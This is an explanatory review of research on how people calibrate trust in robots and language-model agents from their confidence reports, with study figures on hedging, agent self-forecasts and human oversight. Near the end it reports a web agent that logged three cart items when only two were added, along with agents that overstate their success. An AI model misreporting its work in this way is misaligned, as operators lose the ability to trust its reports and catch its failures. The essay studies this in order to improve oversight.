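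Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. A version of the delta rule updates both after each outcome. At the start, b averaged 0.60, so people took a stated confidence of 50% to mean a 65% chance that the AI was right. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b was −1.9, and they took the same 50% to mean a 13% chance.

This was an unusually easy signal to learn. Someone who used it perfectly could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, far more often than most robot failure predictors would allow. An operator may also wait weeks for 50 outcomes and never learn some of them. The two studies suggest that people can correct a consistent bias when they see the results, but rarely notice a modest one otherwise.

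### Feeling that one understands the robot

In 2016, Wang, Pynadath and Hill's *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* tested whether confidence figures and explanations help people judge a simulated robot. The robot scouted buildings and reported whether each was safe. The person then either put on protective gear, which took time, or went in without it and risked a fatal injury. The analysis covered 140 people, who each worked with one of six versions of the robot for three missions.

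Half of the versions were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen. Some versions stated only their conclusion, some added a confidence figure such as 78%, and some described what each sensor had detected. These additions made no significant difference with the perfect robot but helped a great deal with the faulty one:

| Faulty robot | Conclusion only | With confidence | With observations |
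|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched its advice | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Missions completed | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Felt they understood its decisions, out of 7 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The differences in how often people followed the faulty robot were not statistically significant, but the differences in how often they decided correctly were. The robot was wrong about one time in six, so always following it would have produced about 83% correct decisions. People who saw confidence figures did better than that, so they must have recognised some of its errors.

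People who saw only the robot's confidence figures felt that they understood its decisions almost as well as people who saw its observations did. Wang and colleagues call this concerning, because a confidence figure doesn't show how the robot reaches a decision. People who saw only the figures could not tell that the robot's camera needed repair.

People may have felt they understood the robot partly because they saw it succeed. Those who worked with the perfect robot and saw only its conclusions rated their understanding at 5.8, although it explained nothing. Some may also have taken "understanding" to mean knowing when to follow the robot, and the confidence figures helped with that. The researchers did not test what people knew about the robot.

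Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people's average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after they read the AI's explanations, but their accuracy did not improve. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, explaining an AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. They were more confident when the AI's uncertainty was lower.

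Higher trust can also be justified. Wang and colleagues suggest that giving confidence figures or observations made the faulty robot more useful, and that people trusted it more for that reason. They contrast this with *The role of trust in automation reliance*, the 2003 research described earlier, in which an advance explanation led people to excuse an aid's errors without helping them spot those errors. If a machine is much better than the person, even indiscriminate trust can improve results. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Lai and Tan in which the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so anything that led people to accept more of its advice made them more accurate.

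This defence works for the faulty robot only while its confidence figures remain informative. People who saw the figures trusted the faulty robot as much as the perfect one, although the questions were about its ability and it still made mistakes. Its confidence fell when it was wrong because its other sensors contradicted the camera. If the camera missed gunmen who kept quiet, the microphone would not contradict it, and the robot could report with high confidence that the building was safe.

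## What does this research imply for language-model agents that say how sure they are?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Much like a robot's operator, the agent's operator must decide whether to let it continue, check its work or take over. The take-over rule still applies, with the time spent checking counted as one of the downsides. But a language model produces text, so its confidence report may be just one more sentence in a fluent argument that its work is right.

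### Words, percentages, repeated answers and internal probabilities

A model can express confidence in words ("I'm not sure, but...") or state a percentage when asked. Software can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers name the same city, the agreement is 80%. Another method is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, which users don't normally see.

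These probabilities can mislead, because a model may phrase the same fact in several ways. It might be equally likely to begin with "Paris" or "The capital", which makes each look like a 50% guess. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

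The answer format can greatly change how sure a model says it is. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to give a number on a scale. In this test, the numbers were much less informative than the phrases, even though a number looks more precise.

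Training may be able to close this gap. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), trained models expressed their underlying confidence about as faithfully in words (scores of 0.73 to 0.78) as in numbers (0.78 to 0.81). However, a report that matches a model's underlying confidence can still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, as the title of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests.

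Discrimination seems to be the harder part. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed earlier research and found typical discrimination scores of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions, where 0.5 is chance. As an example of the consequences, it describes a model that is wrong 25% of the time and would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

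### How people respond to hedged answers

The words a language model uses to express confidence strongly affect how often people rely on its answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers 4% of the time when they were introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's".

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of how hedging affects decisions. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Everyone could also search the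 web.

| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 74% | – |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with the AI without hedges. They made people more accurate and less willing to use the AI, but hardly changed how trustworthy people thought it was.

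The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. Hedging helped because it made people more cautious about an AI that was wrong half the time. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, random hedging would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about three-quarters of the time. For hedging to help, a more accurate AI would therefore need to hedge more often on wrong answers than on correct ones.

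Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of better-placed hedges. First, 122 people read ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models' internal probabilities were higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the correct answer only 59% to 60% of the time, so the explanations had left out most of the information in the probabilities about which answers were correct.

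Another 179 people read explanations that the researchers had made to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The surer an explanation sounded, the more likely people thought the answer was to be right. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

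Yet people did not answer more multiple-choice questions correctly themselves. Most knew too little about the subjects to correct the model. When they changed its answer, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time.

### From one answer to fifty steps

An agent can report accurate confidence in each step and still mislead its operator about the whole task. Suppose that fixing a program takes 50 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability 0.98, and one failure ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An agent that reported 98% at each step would be calibrated, but an operator who took 98% as the chance of a working program would greatly overestimate it.

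Small errors in an agent's reported confidence also add up over many steps. If each step actually succeeds 97% of the time, the chance of finishing a 50-step task is 22%. To finish 90% of such tasks, the agent would need to succeed on about 99.8% of steps.

Real steps aren't independent, though. An agent can see that a test has failed and repair its mistake, which makes it more likely to finish. Steps in the same task also tend to be similarly difficult. If every step succeeds in half of an agent's tasks, and 96% of steps succeed in the other half, the average is still 98%. But the agent finishes all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or about 56% overall. Its operator needs an estimate for the task at hand, and can't work that out from the average success rate per step.

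*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) adds that tools and changing surroundings create further uncertainty, and that labelled runs are expensive to collect. It proposes calculating confidence from the whole run, including how the model's uncertainty changed from step to step.

### Agents' forecasts before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents can predict their own success. Coding agents using GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 real software problems. Stronger models have since replaced all three. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and once the code was finished.

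| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after 25% of steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average estimate after 50% of steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average estimate after 75% of steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average estimate of the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |

Confidence fell as the work went on, then jumped once there was finished code to look at. The fall was about as large in successful runs as in failed ones, so it was almost useless as a warning. An operator who took over whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted successful runs too.

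Estimates of finished code barely separated successes from failures, scoring between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before any work began scored slightly higher for all three models, between 0.53 and 0.64, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code draws attention away from how hard the problem is.

Telling the second agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that failed an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave the same fix 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information. For Gemini and Claude, this approach also seemed to make the agent better at telling good code from bad, but for GPT it lowered confidence in both.

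For GPT, Platt scaling, the correction described earlier, cut the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting, but left discrimination at 0.58. The corrected estimates would be little help in choosing which code to review, like those of the robot that reports 86% on every stretch. The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it, so agents that can run their own tests might do better.

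Training can also improve an agent's forecasts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to state, at every step, the chance that the whole task would succeed. The main reward was 1 minus the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), as in the Brier score. If the true chance is 40%, the average reward is 0.76 for stating 40% and 0.51 for stating 90%, so exaggerating lowers the reward.

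On recorded runs of text-based games and a simulated online shop, discrimination rose from near chance (0.46 to 0.58) to between 0.68 and 0.85. However, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored 0.79 to 0.86, which matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the three settings. An operator could therefore have learned nearly as much from those two measures.

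After Hathidara trained the agent on its own live attempts, the agent could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Such forecasts could help an operator decide whether to delegate a task, but not when to step in.

Other methods predict whether an agent will succeed without relying on its own statement. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from a model's internal activity during three kinds of programming task, and did better than methods based on its output. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes forecasts based on the model, the software around it and features of the task. Some of those features come from the correct solution, which an operator wouldn't have for a new problem.

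### Would a report on every action help?

In the cockpit experiment, pilots who saw an icing aid's confidence change used its advice better than pilots who knew only its average reliability. The idea that agents should likewise report their confidence in each action to the people supervising them is still an inference from other kinds of automation, and the closest evidence from language models is discouraging.

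In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on each uncertain word.

More detail did not clearly make people more careful. Word-by-word highlighting raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose whether the model was right or wrong. Scores for each reasoning step left agreement unchanged, but people opened the model's links on 32% of questions instead of 56% and searched the web less. They seem to have used the scores in place of checking. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the skipped checks may not have helped much on these questions.

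The pilots' signal was accurate by design, while these scores came from a model that was often overconfident. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that good step-by-step reports would help, but it suggests that detailed, poor reports can lead people to skip the checks that would expose them. Reasoning steps also differ from actions, which may delete a file or send a message.

A similar problem appeared when people checked a web-browsing agent. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people judge whether the agent's answers were correct. One version of the interface showed the usual record of the agent's actions, and the other added a list of the task's requirements, with a green tick beside each one the agent had judged to be met. The ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so they also appeared beside requirements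 it had wrongly treated as met.

People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the list and 35 of 48 without it. They found errors faster with the list, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it. With so few people, these figures are only suggestive, but they fit the pattern of displays making people feel better informed without helping them decide.

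### Can agents ask for attention at the right moment?

Robots that asked for help at well-chosen moments let people get more done with less effort. There is evidence that people respond when language-model agents signal trouble, but much less evidence that agents can do so reliably.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

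Participants readily recognised the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. The agent gave no confidence reports, so the experiment can't show whether a warning about the silent defects would have helped, only that participants had much room to improve.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop holds up, an occasional alarm would not keep operators watchful, and a signal would have to arrive with the faulty work itself.

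The falling confidence in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment would have been a poor trigger for such a signal. By the time Claude had completed three-quarters of its steps, the average estimate was 17%, so an alarm set at 50% would probably have gone off in most runs, including many that succeeded. Failed tests and contradictions between an agent's report and the state of its files may be better triggers, because they don't depend on the agent's assessment of its own work.

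### Measuring what people catch

Robot experiments repeatedly found that trust and reliance can change separately, and research on AI advice supports this. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. Only one deliberately introduced AI errors and measured what people did next, and in that study reliance fell less than trust ratings. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* (Marusich, Files and colleagues) recommends measuring both trust and reliance.

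*ParallelPilot* (2026) provides some direct evidence from agents. It describes a tool that helps people supervise several coding agents. With the tool, people ran up to 3.25 agents at once on average, compared with 2.31 without it, and finished more work. Their trust in the agents' output did not differ significantly (4.69 with the tool and 4.50 without it), so researchers using only a trust questionnaire would have missed most of what the tool changed.

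Good supervision of an agent can look like inactivity, so counting interventions isn't enough to measure it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who fixed a silent defect went without typing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The people who fixed it were probably reading. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

Researchers who test confidence displays should therefore plant known defects in an agent's work. They could measure how many of the defects people catch, how much correct work people needlessly redo, and how long the checking and rework take.

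### Where the comparison with robots weakens

An operator can see that a robot is stuck against a wall, but a language-model agent can fail and still report success. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' earlier tests, a web agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart held only two.

People who use agents may also look in the wrong place for errors. In *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), programmers viewed the running app more often and checked the code less often when they used a coding agent than when they used an AI that didn't act by itself. They viewed the app in 83% of their exchanges with the agent, compared with 47% with the other AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A working screen and a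 passed test are both reasonable evidence, but neither would reveal a defect that doesn't affect the screen or the test results.

Operators who judge an agent by experience will also overestimate its reliability if they miss some of its failures. If an agent fails on 30% of tasks and its operator notices 40% of those failures, it will seem to succeed 88% of the time instead of 70%. As with the robot that misses cracks in a tank, a stated success rate is more useful when failures are hidden, provided that someone has checked the results independently.

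In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling which were right. An agent that explains at length why it is 80% sure may therefore be more convincing than one that only states the figure, even if both are equally likely to fail. A robot display that shows only a number can't have this effect, because it gives no explanation.

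Commercial pressure may push in the same direction. First-person hedges made participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment more accurate but less willing to use the AI, so a developer who trained a model on users' preferences could end up rewarding it for sounding sure. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't involve training a model. Hathidara's reward shows that developers can instead train for honest forecasts.

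Agents can also produce work faster than people can review it. Kaddour and colleagues' agents took up to about 15 minutes per problem. Three agents working at that pace would finish 12 changes an hour. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants took an average of 10.8 minutes to complete a short task and fix its silent defect. At that rate, the operator would need over two hours to deal with the 12 changes.

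In another respect, agents are easier to supervise than robots, because a robot approaching a staircase needs a decision within seconds, while an agent's code can wait for review. The web agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied asks for approval before any action it can't undo. When work can wait, a confidence report has to show the operator which work is most likely to be wrong, so they can review it first, rather than tell them when to take control. The coding agents' estimates of their finished code ranked it barely better than a random order would.
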